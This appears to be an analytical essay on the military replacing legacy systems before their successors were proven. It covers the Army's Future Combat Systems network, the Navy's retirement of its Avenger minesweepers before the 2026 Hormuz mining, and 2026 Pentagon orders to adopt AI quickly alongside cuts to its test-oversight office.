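When the programme ended, the Army still had its Abrams tanks, Bradley infantry carriers and Paladin howitzers, so it could cancel the replacements without leaving any brigade unable to fight. It planned to upgrade the Abrams, the Paladin and the Stryker, and to put MRAPs into 20 brigades. Tank crews in Iraq still had their armour while the Army was finding out that the substitute for it did not work. In Vietnam, by contrast, F-4s without guns had met North Vietnamese fighters before the services knew how badly the F-4s' missiles would perform.

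The Army kept the first brigade's tanks more because of delays than caution. It had intended to replace the old vehicles in these brigades, but the program fell behind before the Army had to give up the tanks. Even under the original schedule, no unit would have been usable until the end of 2010. If the Army had retired the tanks early to save money or force the change, as services sometimes do, soldiers would have had to wait for the next new vehicle, the Ground Combat Vehicle, which early plans scheduled for first delivery in late 2017.

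The Army did somewhat neglect its older equipment. In addition to the $14 billion shortfall in the 2002 budget, near the end of the programme the Army proposed postponing upgrades to the Abrams and Bradley to free money for Future Combat Systems. Those vehicles were less modern than they could have been, but they worked, and the Army could resume the upgrades after it cancelled their replacements.

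## The radios and software of Future Combat Systems

Crews in Future Combat Systems vehicles were to rely on information instead of heavy armour for protection, but the radios and software needed to deliver it did not yet exist. In 2008 GAO reported that software would control about 95 per cent of what the brigade's equipment did. More than three-quarters of that software was for the network. The programme was therefore highly vulnerable to integration failure, because even if the vehicles, guns and sensors all worked, crews behind thin armour would be in danger if the network failed or arrived late.

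### How a sighting was supposed to reach a crew

If a sensor hidden beside a road photographed an enemy tank, five layers of the network had to work before a crew several kilometres away could act on the picture.

1. A radio had to send the picture. The Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS) was a family of radios in which software did much of the work that circuits do in an ordinary set. One radio could handle several kinds of signal, called waveforms, by running different programs. One waveform was to link vehicles, and another was to link soldiers, sensors and missiles.
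2. The Warfighter Information Network-Tactical (WIN-T) had to connect the brigade to higher headquarters and other forces while its vehicles were moving. In Iraq in 2003, units had to stop to receive detailed intelligence.
3. SOSCOE, the System of Systems Common Operating Environment, had to pass the data between programs. It was a layer of software between each computer's operating system and its applications, so that programs from different companies could work together.
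4. Fusion software had to combine the reports. If a drone also saw the tank, the crew's map should show one tank, not two.
5. Battle-command software had to display the tank and help a commander decide which unit should attack it.

Programmers could write the fusion software early, but they could not know whether it worked until the radios delivered real reports and SOSCOE passed them on. SOSCOE's developers received some of their requirements late, then delivered one version late and without functions that many other companies were counting on.

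### Why a moving network slows down as it grows

A mobile phone needs one radio link to a fixed mast, but a moving brigade has no masts, so each radio in the planned network also had to relay other people's messages. This is called a mobile ad hoc network. The messages' routes would change whenever a vehicle drove behind a hill or out of range.

Radios near one another share the same frequencies and have to take turns. In a simple example, an area consists of squares that do not interfere with one another. Each square has ten radios sharing a channel of 10 megabits per second, so each radio can transmit 1 megabit per second. A radio can reach only its own square and the squares that share a side with it, but it sends messages to other radios chosen at random. Relays have to repeat messages to more distant squares, and each repetition uses capacity that another message could have used.

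| Squares | Radios | Average transmissions per message | Left for each radio's own messages | Time to send a 1-megabyte photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 kilobits per second | 8 seconds |
| 4 | 40 | 1.25 | 800 | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.6 | 150 | 53 seconds |
| 484 | 4,840 | 14.6 | 68 | about 2 minutes |

In the largest network, about 14 of every 15 transmissions a radio makes relay other people's messages. A real brigade might do better, because units talk mostly to their neighbours, or worse, because transmissions in nearby squares do interfere with each other and jamming forces radios to resend messages. Military radios also transmit as weakly and as seldom as they can, to avoid detection. Weak signals do not travel far, so messages need more relays. A stronger transmitter would drain the battery faster in a radio that a soldier carries.

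The Army planned a network of more than 5,000 nodes, or connection points, on over 1,500 radio sets. GAO warned that relaying could eventually use up all the capacity of such a network, and said researchers had not yet solved the underlying problems. By March 2009 the Army had tested the network with only 30 nodes, according to GAO. In the example above, a 30-node network loses no more than a fifth of its capacity, so a good result at that size would be little evidence that the network would work with 5,000.

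In a July 2007 review, the Army and Boeing identified seven high risks to the network, including a high probability that it would fail to deliver the most valuable information on time.

### The growth of the code

The Army's estimate of the software it needed more than tripled in six years. The table gives the estimates in millions of lines of code. The last column converts reused and adapted code into the equivalent amount of new code, which better reflects the programmers' workload.

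| Date of estimate | All code | Equivalent new code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 | 33.7 | 12.8 |
| January 2006 | 63.8 | 17.1 |
| August 2007 | 95.1 | 19.6 |
| 2009 | more than 114 | not given |

GAO compared the 2007 figure with the next two largest military software projects, the P-8A patrol aircraft at 24.5 million lines of code and the Joint Strike Fighter at 22.9 million. Army officials attributed the latest surge to operating-system software, which they had greatly underestimated in 2003.

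The last column supports their explanation. Between 2006 and 2007 the total rose by 31.3 million lines, but the equivalent new code rose by only 2.5 million. The programmers' workload had grown by about half since 2003, much less than the total suggests. But existing code still has to work with the rest of the system, and the new code was also exceeding its forecasts, by 6 per cent in the first of five planned versions and already by 17 per cent in the second. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, predicted at least $3 billion in extra development costs, partly because of software, but the Army disagreed.

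More than 100 companies were developing the software, working on its 52 main packages at the same time. Many did not know exactly what to build. The makers of a robot weighing less than 30 pounds were told that it had to carry a fire extinguisher and survive a direct lightning strike, because the Army and Boeing had failed to distinguish it from much larger robots, one of which weighed two and a half tons. Four of the five developers GAO examined had postponed some functions to later versions or dropped them. Each postponement also delayed the tests that might have exposed a fault.

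The schedule made a network failure especially dangerous. Engineers were to finish the detailed vehicle designs in 2009 and 2010, but the first large network test was not due until 2012, and the complete battle-command software not until 2013. If the network then performed worse than expected, engineers would have had little chance to compensate by adding armour to the vehicles.

### Radios from other programmes

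JTRS and WIN-T had their own managers, budgets and schedules. This made sense because other forces needed the same radios, and a brigade with its own private network could not easily communicate with them. But separate management left Future Combat Systems dependent on two essential systems that it did not control. RAND found that the programme's requirements sometimes conflicted with those of the outside systems, which made the engineers' work harder.

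By 2008 the Pentagon had restructured the two outside programmes, JTRS and WIN-T, several times, but they were still not synchronised with Future Combat Systems, according to GAO. That year, independent reviewers questioned the Army's claim that the JTRS vehicle radio had reached technology readiness level 6. Neither JTRS nor WIN-T had enough money to develop everything the new brigades required.

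In early 2009, Army officials did not expect the radios to meet the programme's requirements fully until about 2017 or 2018, and then only if funding increased and development succeeded. The first new brigade was due in 2015. Even if Boeing and its suppliers had delivered everything else on time, the brigade would have waited two or three years for the radios that were supposed to protect it.

### Soldiers test the first equipment

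The Army planned to give existing infantry brigades some of the new equipment early, in a package called Increment 1. The package continued after Future Combat Systems was cancelled in June 2009. It contained a small drone, a small ground robot, two kinds of ground sensor, a missile launcher and a network kit. The network kit, a computer and a JTRS radio mounted on a vehicle, collected images from the sensors and passed them on.

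An infantry company tried the equipment in Texas in August and September 2009. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, judged in *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)* that none of it was ready for combat. An Army official later admitted that it had not been "ready for prime time", according to Defense Media Network's *The Army's Way Ahead*. The manufacturers then made 160 corrections, including 86 design changes. Engineers tested the corrected equipment in New Mexico in July 2010, and a battalion tried it there in September with two of its companies equipped.

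The table shows the average number of hours between failures that put the equipment out of action. It covers everything except the missile launcher, which the Army tested separately.

| Equipment | Required | Soldiers, 2009 | Engineers, July 2010 | Soldiers, September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network kit | 112 | 33 | below requirement | 79 |
| Small drone | 23 | 1.5 | 107 | 3.1 |
| Ground sensors for open country | 127 | not given | 595 | 308 |
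| Ground sensors for buildings | 105 | not given | 503 | 157 |
| Small robot | 42 | below requirement | 339 | 178 |

GAO puts the drone's 2009 figure at about five hours rather than 1.5, still far below the requirement. The first brigade was to receive 81 network kits. If all of them ran continuously and each failed every 79 hours, the brigade would have about one kit failure an hour.

All the equipment with figures for both 2010 tests did worse with soldiers than with engineers, but the drone's drop from 107 hours to 3.1 was unusually large. DOT&E counted 19 failures in the soldiers' test. Four were crashes, possibly because the drone had no fuel gauge and the operator had to estimate how much fuel was in it and type in the figure. Another three involved lost radio links. The Army had intended soldiers to carry the drone in backpacks, but these soldiers never did because it was heavy and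 bulky.

The ground sensors were reliable by 2010 but gave the battalion little useful intelligence. According to DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)*, their pictures were often dark and blurry, and soldiers found them heavy and difficult to hide.

The network kit performed its basic functions, but it did not help the troops carry out their missions. DOT&E found that the kit took between 25 minutes and 10 hours to become fully operational. The sensors collected about 4,000 images, and the kits forwarded five of them to higher headquarters. The kit's JTRS radio was also supposed to do the job of the Army's existing voice radio, but its secure voice link was so unreliable that leaders went back to the older sets, which was possible only because the Army had not yet taken them away.

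The robot was the one system DOT&E considered ready in 2010. Soldiers used it successfully on a range of missions, almost always without the network. DOT&E reported that they set up the necessary link on 4 of 35 tasks and sent one image to a network kit in the whole test. The soldiers might have sent more if connecting had been quicker. But DOT&E judged that the sensors' information had limited value above company level, which weakens the case for sending it across a brigade.

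### Production before the equipment was ready

On 24 December 2009, after the equipment did poorly in its first test with soldiers, Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, approved limited production for one brigade. Inside Defense described the decision as reluctant. Carter acknowledged in his memorandum that the network was immature, that its value to troops was unclear and that the equipment had major reliability problems. But he wanted to support troops already at war, and directed the Army to send them each component as soon as it was ready.

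Carter made the decision cautiously, limiting the purchase to one brigade set and requiring monthly reports on reliability. The Army planned to use the set in a full operational test in 2011, according to Defense Media Network. Carter also ordered a comparison between a brigade with the new equipment and one without it.

GAO still considered the approval premature. Nobody had designated any of the systems as urgent, and Carter had not specified how well they had to perform before the Army could buy more. The soldiers' test had also relied partly on stand-in radios. The Army had planned to run three tests in 12 weeks and then spend 8 to 12 weeks analysing the last one before the decision, even though it had needed eight months to report on a single test in 2008.

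The Army's own testers rated the equipment more favorably than DOT&E did, finding everything they could assess effective with limitations, but they agreed that it was too unreliable to be suitable for troops. The brigades were receiving the equipment in addition to what they already had, so a bad purchase would waste money and training time but would not leave them without radios.

### The missile launcher and the vehicle radio

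Carter's approval did not cover the missile launcher, a box of 15 missiles that could hit targets up to 40 kilometres away. Inside Defense reported that soldiers test-fired six missiles between 26 January and 5 February 2010, and four failed. According to Defense One's *Embattled missile program meets its demise* (2010), a senior DOT&E official then told a Senate subcommittee that the missile was 61 per cent reliable, below the required 85 per cent.

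The 61 per cent figure probably overstates the missile's reliability. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the missile had succeeded in 12 of 17 earlier tests. Adding the soldiers' two successes in six shots gives 14 out of 23, or 61 per cent, so the official's figure seems to combine both series. The missile worked only a third of the time when soldiers fired it, though six shots are too few for a precise estimate, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, said it had fixed the faults.

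Price also counted against the missile. Each was expected to cost $300,000, though Raytheon thought it could reduce this to below $200,000. The Pentagon cancelled the launcher in May 2010 as poor value. Raytheon told the Arizona Daily Star that the decision was disappointing after an investment of more than $1 billion over ten years.

The JTRS vehicle radio lasted a little longer. In 2010 its development was still about a year behind the equipment that depended on it, and the Pentagon cancelled the radio in October 2011.

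## Retired minesweepers and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The Army still had its tanks when the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, but the Navy had less to fall back on in the Persian Gulf in 2026. In 2025 it had decommissioned the four minesweepers it kept in Bahrain and replaced them with three Littoral Combat Ships, which were to clear mines from a distance with unmanned boats and helicopters. Iran then mined the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf. By the American account, clearing the main shipping routes took more than four months.

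### How the Avengers hunted mines

Sea mines are cheap, and old designs still work. In 1988 an Iranian contact mine of a First World War design tore a 15-foot hole in an American frigate, according to FPRI's *The Mine Gap* (2026). Contact mines explode when a ship hits them, while influence mines react to a passing ship's magnetic field or noise. Some mines float below the surface on a cable, and others lie on the seabed.

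Navies clear mines in two ways. In minehunting, a crew searches with sonar, examines each suspicious object and destroys the mines one at a time. In minesweeping, a vessel tows gear that cuts the mines' cables, or that imitates a ship's magnetic field and noise so that the mines explode harmlessly. Sweeping avoids the slow work of examining each object, but it misses any mine that the gear fails to trigger.

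From the 1980s onwards, the Navy commissioned 14 Avenger-class ships that could both hunt and sweep mines. Their fibreglass-covered wooden hulls had so little magnetism that the ships could work inside a minefield. Crews found objects with sonar and identified them with a tethered remotely operated vehicle. Ceder (2026), in *The US has several options to counter Iranian mines*, credits the class with destroying more than 1,000 mines off Kuwait during the Gulf War.

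### A ship that stays outside the minefield

The Littoral Combat Ship came from the same network-centric thinking as Future Combat Systems. It was meant to be small, fast and lightly crewed, and to get most of its abilities from vehicles linked to it by radio. The Navy planned three equipment packages, for fighting small boats, submarines and mines, which crews could swap within days. The mine package now has four main parts.

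- A laser on a helicopter looks for mines near the surface.
- A launcher, which a helicopter lowers into the water, releases a small explosive vehicle. A fibre-optic cable connects the vehicle to the helicopter while it approaches the mine.
- An unmanned boat tows a sonar along a planned track to find mines on cables or on the seabed.
- The same kind of boat can instead tow a magnetic cable and a noise generator to sweep mines.

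A remote operator supervises the boat, and sailors can study the sonar recordings after it returns to decide which objects may be mines, according to DOT&E's *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*. The package therefore leaves more judgement to people than Patriot's automatic mode did.

The ship's hull is aluminium, so it has to stay outside the minefield. In 2007 GAO noted that this made knowing a minefield's boundaries especially important. The Navy had cut its spending on locating those boundaries, although better maps could have shortened clearance by 30 to 75 per cent.

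The Navy also ordered the ships in large numbers before showing that the packages worked. Francis (2016) called this "buy before you fly" in *Littoral Combat Ship and Frigate*, GAO's testimony to a Senate committee. The table compares the early plan with Francis's later figures and the date the Navy declared the mine package ready.

| | Early plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per ship, in 2005 dollars | $220 million | $478 million (2016 estimate) |
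| First ship ready for operations | 2007 | 2013, with partial capability |
| Mine package ready | 2010 | 2023 |
| Time to swap packages | A matter of days | Up to 29 days |

The Navy had meanwhile lowered its standard for the mine package. According to a GAO assessment that Fabey (2021) reported, the Navy no longer required the package to clear mines at a set rate, and mainly required its parts to work with the ship and communicate with it.

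### The remote vehicle that failed at sea

The first version of the package depended on the Remote Multi-Mission Vehicle, a diesel craft that travelled partly submerged and towed the sonar. The Navy tried it aboard USS Independence from April to August 2015, and DOT&E's *FY15 Navy Programs* gives the results.

- The vehicle averaged 17.7 hours between serious failures, against a requirement of 75.
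- With four vehicles available, the ship managed about 5 hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the planned pace.
- Only 15 of 24 launches returned to the ship with any of the expected data. On six occasions, support boats had to tow a vehicle to port.
- Maintenance staff ashore worked about 38 hours for each hour of minehunting.

Suppose a shipping lane is 2 kilometres wide and 45 kilometres long, and the sonar searches a strip 200 metres wide at 9 kilometres an hour. Searching the whole lane once would take 50 hours. A ship would need ten weeks at the pace of the 2015 trial and less than one week at the planned pace. The number of mines makes little difference to the search, because the crew has to cover the whole lane whether it contains two mines or two hundred.

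The laser and the sonar also flagged too many harmless objects as mines. Extra passes removed most of these false contacts in some conditions, but took more time. The helicopter's explosive vehicle could not attack mines near the surface, because the blast might have damaged the helicopter. DOT&E expected that in some likely scenarios the vehicle would be unable to attack most of the mines, leaving them to explosive-disposal teams or other units.

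The Navy viewed the same trial more favourably. Moton (2016), who managed the programme, reported that the package had exceeded its requirement for the percentage of mines cleared, though the remote vehicle's reliability was unsatisfactory. The disagreement may be partly due to the trial's set-up, which did not require the ship to clear the water from which it operated. DOT&E estimated that doing so would have nearly tripled the time. Lockheed Martin, which built the vehicle, blamed the failures largely on maintenance and integration with the rest of the package.

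The Navy cancelled the system in early 2016, after about two decades of development. According to DOT&E's *FY16 Navy Programs*, the Navy concluded that tests run from the shore had made the vehicle seem more mature than it was. The Navy still had 11 older mine ships. In a statement reproduced in USNI News' *Navy Will Not Buy More RMMVs, Will Pursue System of Systems Approach* (2016), it promised a successor "tested and delivered to the Fleet before legacy systems reach end of life".

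### The evidence when the Avengers retired

The unmanned boat took over the remote vehicle's job. The Navy tested the boat's sweep gear in 2021 and the combined package off Southern California in August 2022. But the Navy had fielded the two helicopter systems in 2016 without an operational test, and the 2022 test only partly covered them, according to DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal year 2022. Defense Daily's *DoD IG* reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the Navy had improperly declared three of the package's systems operational.

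In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified that the new ships and the Navy's "expeditionary" mine-clearance units, which include explosive-disposal teams, together met the requirements for the Middle East. The certification supported retiring the Avengers and the older MH-53E minesweeping helicopters in the region. DOT&E's published findings up to then were incomplete or poor.

| Part of the package | Operational testing | DOT&E's finding |
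|---|---|---|
| Helicopter laser | Limited | Low reliability before fielding, too little data since |
| Helicopter's explosive vehicle | Limited | Low reliability before fielding, too little data since |
| Boat with sonar | 2022, incomplete | Software failures that needed correction and another test |
| Boat with sweep gear | 2021, some events missed | Unsuitable because of low reliability and availability |
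| Whole package | 2022, incomplete | Too little data to judge effectiveness |

The package might have worked well, but there was too little data to tell. The annual report for fiscal year 2024, the last before the certification, stated that the Navy had run no operational tests of the package that year and planned no more (DOT&E, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*).

The sweep gear mattered most for the Avengers' retirement, because it was to be the Navy's only means of sweeping mines at sea after the last Avenger retired. DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)* reports that the gear was available 29 per cent of the time when operated from a Littoral Combat Ship. If three ships each carried one set and the failures were independent, at least one set would be available about 64 per cent of the time, and all three about 2 per cent. A Navy official said the service had fixed the reliability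 problems, according to Defense Daily's *Navy Has Fixed UISS Reliability Issues In DOT&E Report*. DOT&E still rated the gear unsuitable in March 2026, but it based that rating on its 2022 report, so the rating may be out of date.

The Navy had therefore retired the Avengers in the Gulf before their successor had passed its operational test, which makes this a clear case of early replacement. Congress had tried to prevent this in its defence law for fiscal year 2018, which barred the Navy from spending money to retire Avengers or MH-53E helicopters unless the Secretary of the Navy certified that a replacement met the operational requirements. The Secretary certified this in June 2025, before the operational test was complete.

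### Mines in the strait

The war with Iran began around the end of February 2026. Two of the three replacement ships had recently been in the Gulf, where USS Canberra escorted a merchant ship on 20 January and USS Santa Barbara took part in an exercise on 2 February. By mid-March, Canberra was in the Indian Ocean, and Santa Barbara and the third ship, USS Tulsa, were in port in Singapore, according to Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026).

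Accounts differ on when the mining started. Press reports said Iran had begun by 11 March, a day after American forces destroyed 16 of its minelayers, but on 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said there was "no clear evidence" of mines in the strait. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) dates the mining of the main routes to early April. Iran warned ships about mines on 9 April. Two days later the United States announced that two destroyers were passing through the strait to begin clearing it. Central Command said underwater drones would join them.

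On 4 May the Navy warned that the usual shipping lanes were "extremely hazardous" and told ships to go south through Omani waters. The next day Hegseth said this gave them a safe lane (Ceder 2026, *Pentagon assures safe passage through Strait of Hormuz despite presence of mines*). Some traffic could therefore pass before the usual lanes were cleared. In June Britain and France were completing plans for a multinational clearance operation, and the Royal Navy sent a new underwater mine-disposal system (Schuler 2026, *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*).

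On 28 August Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said American forces had cleared the transit routes. He did not say how many mines they had removed, and the state of the rest of the strait was unclear. Two days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had dismissed similar claims by President Trump, saying only Iran knew where the mines were. Both governments had reasons to present the strait as they did, since the United States wanted ships to return and Iran gained from shipping companies' fear.

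The danger continued after August. *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that an American aircraft destroyed an Iranian unmanned boat in the strait on 29 November, while efforts to clear magnetic mines were still "hotly contested". Iran may have laid new mines by then, or the first operation may have missed some.

### What cleared the routes

Cooper credited the clearance to a force led by Navy divers and SEALs, with help from the aircraft of four services. Slayton's account of Cooper's announcement does not list the Littoral Combat Ships or their unmanned boats among the forces that did the work. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R) credits underwater drones as well as divers. *Clearing the Strait* (Dunn, 2026), an opinion article, goes further and says drones cleared the southern route along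 the coast of Oman.

These underwater drones more likely belonged to the expeditionary units than to the package that had replaced the Avengers, because the Navy had dropped Knifefish, the package's own minehunting underwater drone, in fiscal year 2024. The aircraft may have included helicopters carrying the package's laser or explosive vehicles, but Cooper did not say. Unmanned equipment therefore seems to have helped, but the contribution of the Littoral Combat Ships' package is unknown and may have been small.

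The prominent role of divers is consistent with DOT&E's 2015 warning that the package would have to leave many mines to explosive-disposal teams. In the Navy's favour, its Secretary had certified a combination that included such teams. But divers have to enter the water with the mines, a danger the package was supposed to spare sailors.

### Would the Avengers have helped?

The Navy had good reasons to want a successor, since the Bahrain ships had each served for more than 30 years and an Avenger takes its whole crew into the minefield. On 31 March Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's chief, called the new equipment "a very, very good package" when fully working, but acknowledged that purpose-built ships are the best answer to mines. According to Navy Times' *Minesweeping technology in the Middle East is a very good package* (2026), he found it ironic that the retired Avengers had arrived back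 in the United States just as the need for them rose. Mike Sparks, a retired captain who served on one of the Bahrain ships in the early 2000s, told Military Times that people had doubted the Avengers too and that he expected the new package to succeed.

Other retired captains were less confident. Anthony Cowden objected that the Navy could declare the package operational even if it swept mines only a tenth as well as the old ships. Sam Howard, who had commanded a minesweeper, thought automation had not yet matched crewed systems. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, said that the package had both overcounted and undercounted mines in clear water off California. He added that a lift, a crane and a tow hook had no backup, so one breakdown could stop the work. Preparing the unmanned equipment took about five and a half hours before each mission.

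Despite these criticisms, four Avengers in Bahrain might not have reopened the strait sooner. Commanders might have moved them away from the fighting, and any ship searching slowly for mines near a hostile coast needs protection, so some of the delay before April probably had little to do with the choice of ship. The Avengers were also old, and it is uncertain how many could have worked continuously for months.

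The Navy still had four Avengers in Japan, so it kept some of the old capability. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, expected in March that the Navy would probably have to send them or ask allies for help. Dunn says at least two minesweepers returned to the Gulf. If so, part of the harm from the retirement was the delay before they arrived. That would be a smaller loss than in Vietnam, where F-4 crews had no gun until the Air Force fitted one.

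The replacement ships were absent in mid-March, so the episode also provides limited evidence about their equipment, since a package in Singapore was not being tested in Hormuz. The stronger criticism is that in 2025 the Navy gave up ships with a known record without finding out how well their successors worked.

The Navy is still looking for better equipment. In October 2026 it chose three winners in a competition for ways to destroy mines from a safe distance, less than five months after the competition opened (Ceder, 2026, *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology*). In the Pacific, it may also repeat its 2025 decision. The March 2026 edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* reports that the Navy was planning a separate certification for that region, where the last four Avengers are stationed. The programme office had told the testers it did not intend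 to run the remaining operational evaluation of the two helicopter systems.

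## The Pentagon's orders to adopt AI quickly

The Navy had worked on a successor to the Avengers for two decades when it retired the ships in the Gulf. By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump issued the main orders to adopt AI only in 2026, with deadlines that apply across the armed forces. They seldom named a legacy system that AI should replace, so the Army's cuts since 2025 better show what the forces are giving up.

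### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026, in a six-page strategy from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth ordered the forces to become "AI-first". He wanted staff to rebuild each procedure as they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time. Suppose six officers telephone units every morning and type up a report on fuel stocks. Adding AI to this procedure might mean letting software draft the report. An AI-first headquarters might let software read the fuel gauges and order deliveries. That could save far more time, but nobody would practise collecting the figures by telephone, so the headquarters would lose its fallback.

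Hegseth set up seven "pace-setting projects" to lead the way.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies look for new ways to fight with and against AI |
| Agent Network | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, help to plan campaigns and manage strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | AI improves the forces' simulations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence about enemy technology leads to new weapons in hours instead of years |
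| Project Grant | Commanders deter enemies with changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Three million staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Each project had six months to hold a first demonstration with its intended users.

A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of obstacles included security approvals, contracting, hiring, and test and evaluation. The board cannot waive the rules in Title 10 on operational tests of major weapon programmes. But much AI software falls outside those programmes, so its testing depends largely on the Pentagon's own rules, which the board can waive.

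Hegseth also told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree on a delivery schedule with vendors, so that the forces could have new models "deployed within 30 days of public release". Under that wording, the Pentagon must be able to switch models quickly, but not every unit has to do so. Still, Hegseth made this ability a primary criterion for buying models, and he set no accuracy test for models to pass within the 30 days. The only benchmark he ordered for choosing models was for "objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological tuning. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but cited no evidence for either risk.

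### Memorandum 11 and assurance

Trump gave more attention to reliability in June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four pillars: adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. The assurance pillar requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines robustness, the opposite of brittleness, as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. The Sparrow missile and Patriot's classification software would both have failed this demanding standard.

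Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that Trump named no office to do this work and directed no money to it. Kane is a former government researcher, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation. Trump did, however, give the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October, to write a joint assurance strategy, and asked for standard test methods by the same date. But he named no one to test a particular system or to stop one that fails, and the AI test range he wanted depends on Congress providing the money. Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 30-day rule to this memorandum, but it comes from Hegseth's January strategy.

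In practice, they report, the job has fallen to the Responsible AI Office within the Chief Digital and AI Office. It began writing clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and a return-to-office order. DOT&E, the other office that could do the job, had already lost much of its staff.

### Half as many testers

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected the cut to save $300 million a year. Sources differ on the office's size before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised posts, 106 of them filled. The figures for each section in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89.

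| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office's land warfare section has recovered the least of those that cover a type of warfare, during the Army's reorganisation. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, which interrupted access to test data for about two months.

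The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office oversaw about three programmes for each civilian post before its staff was cut, and about four by January 2026. The ratio would have been about six if the list had stayed at 265.

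Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, the faster route for new technology. The office's staff feared that the services might use that route to avoid operational tests. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

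GAO concluded that troops are now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened. The services still run their own tests, and former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) said that weaker second opinions might not affect safety. Outsiders can no longer check as easily whether safety has suffered. Members of Congress complained in a letter, published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), that the Pentagon had removed all unclassified DOT&E annual reports from the DOT&E website by 31 July.

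### Missed demonstrations and a new command

The seven projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadline and had not disclosed the projects' status. It does not appear to have announced any demonstrations since. Some may have taken place in private, because project leaders report to the deputy secretary every month. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) described work in June that resembles the aims of Agent Network. A delay of a few months is little indication of whether the technology works. But the demonstrations were supposed to supply evidence for wider adoption, and adoption is continuing without that evidence.

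Congress had also authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI across the department and a body to assign responsibility for oversight. Kane and Chaudhry found that by August the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three.

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. It is to have some of the powers of a separate service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a team called Project Agincourt will prepare the command, with a target date of 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set new deadlines. So far the command is an addition, since Hegseth did not announce that it would replace any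 existing unit.

### What the Army has given up

The Army has made real cuts. On 30 April 2025, Hegseth ordered it to get rid of "outdated" formations and equipment, put drones in every division by the end of 2026, and bring AI into its larger headquarters by 2027. The table draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026).

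| Cut | Date or status | Named successor | Does the successor use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven air cavalry squadrons | October–December 2025 | Drone swarms to support the remaining attack helicopters | Probably |
| Eight infantry brigades of about 4,500 soldiers | October 2025 | Mobile brigades of about 1,900, with light vehicles and drones | It does not depend on AI |
| Two brigades that trained foreign armies | October 2025, with two more to follow | None | No |
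| Five large commands | October–December 2025 | Two merged commands | No |
| 1,000 posts at Army headquarters | Ordered in May 2025 | None | No |
| AH-64D attack helicopters | Purchases ended | The AH-64E, a newer crewed model | It does not depend on AI |
| M10 Booker armoured vehicle | Cancelled | None | No |

The Army also asked to divest Paladin howitzers, older anti-tank missiles, Humvees and Gray Eagle drones, according to Army Times' *Army seeks $197 billion FY26 budget with transformation plan at center* (2025). Some of these decisions had nothing to do with AI. The Booker, for example, was too heavy, according to Shephard's *Axe swings on US Army procurements*. The Army also isn't replacing soldiers with software overall, since its fiscal year 2027 budget request would add 18,300 soldiers.

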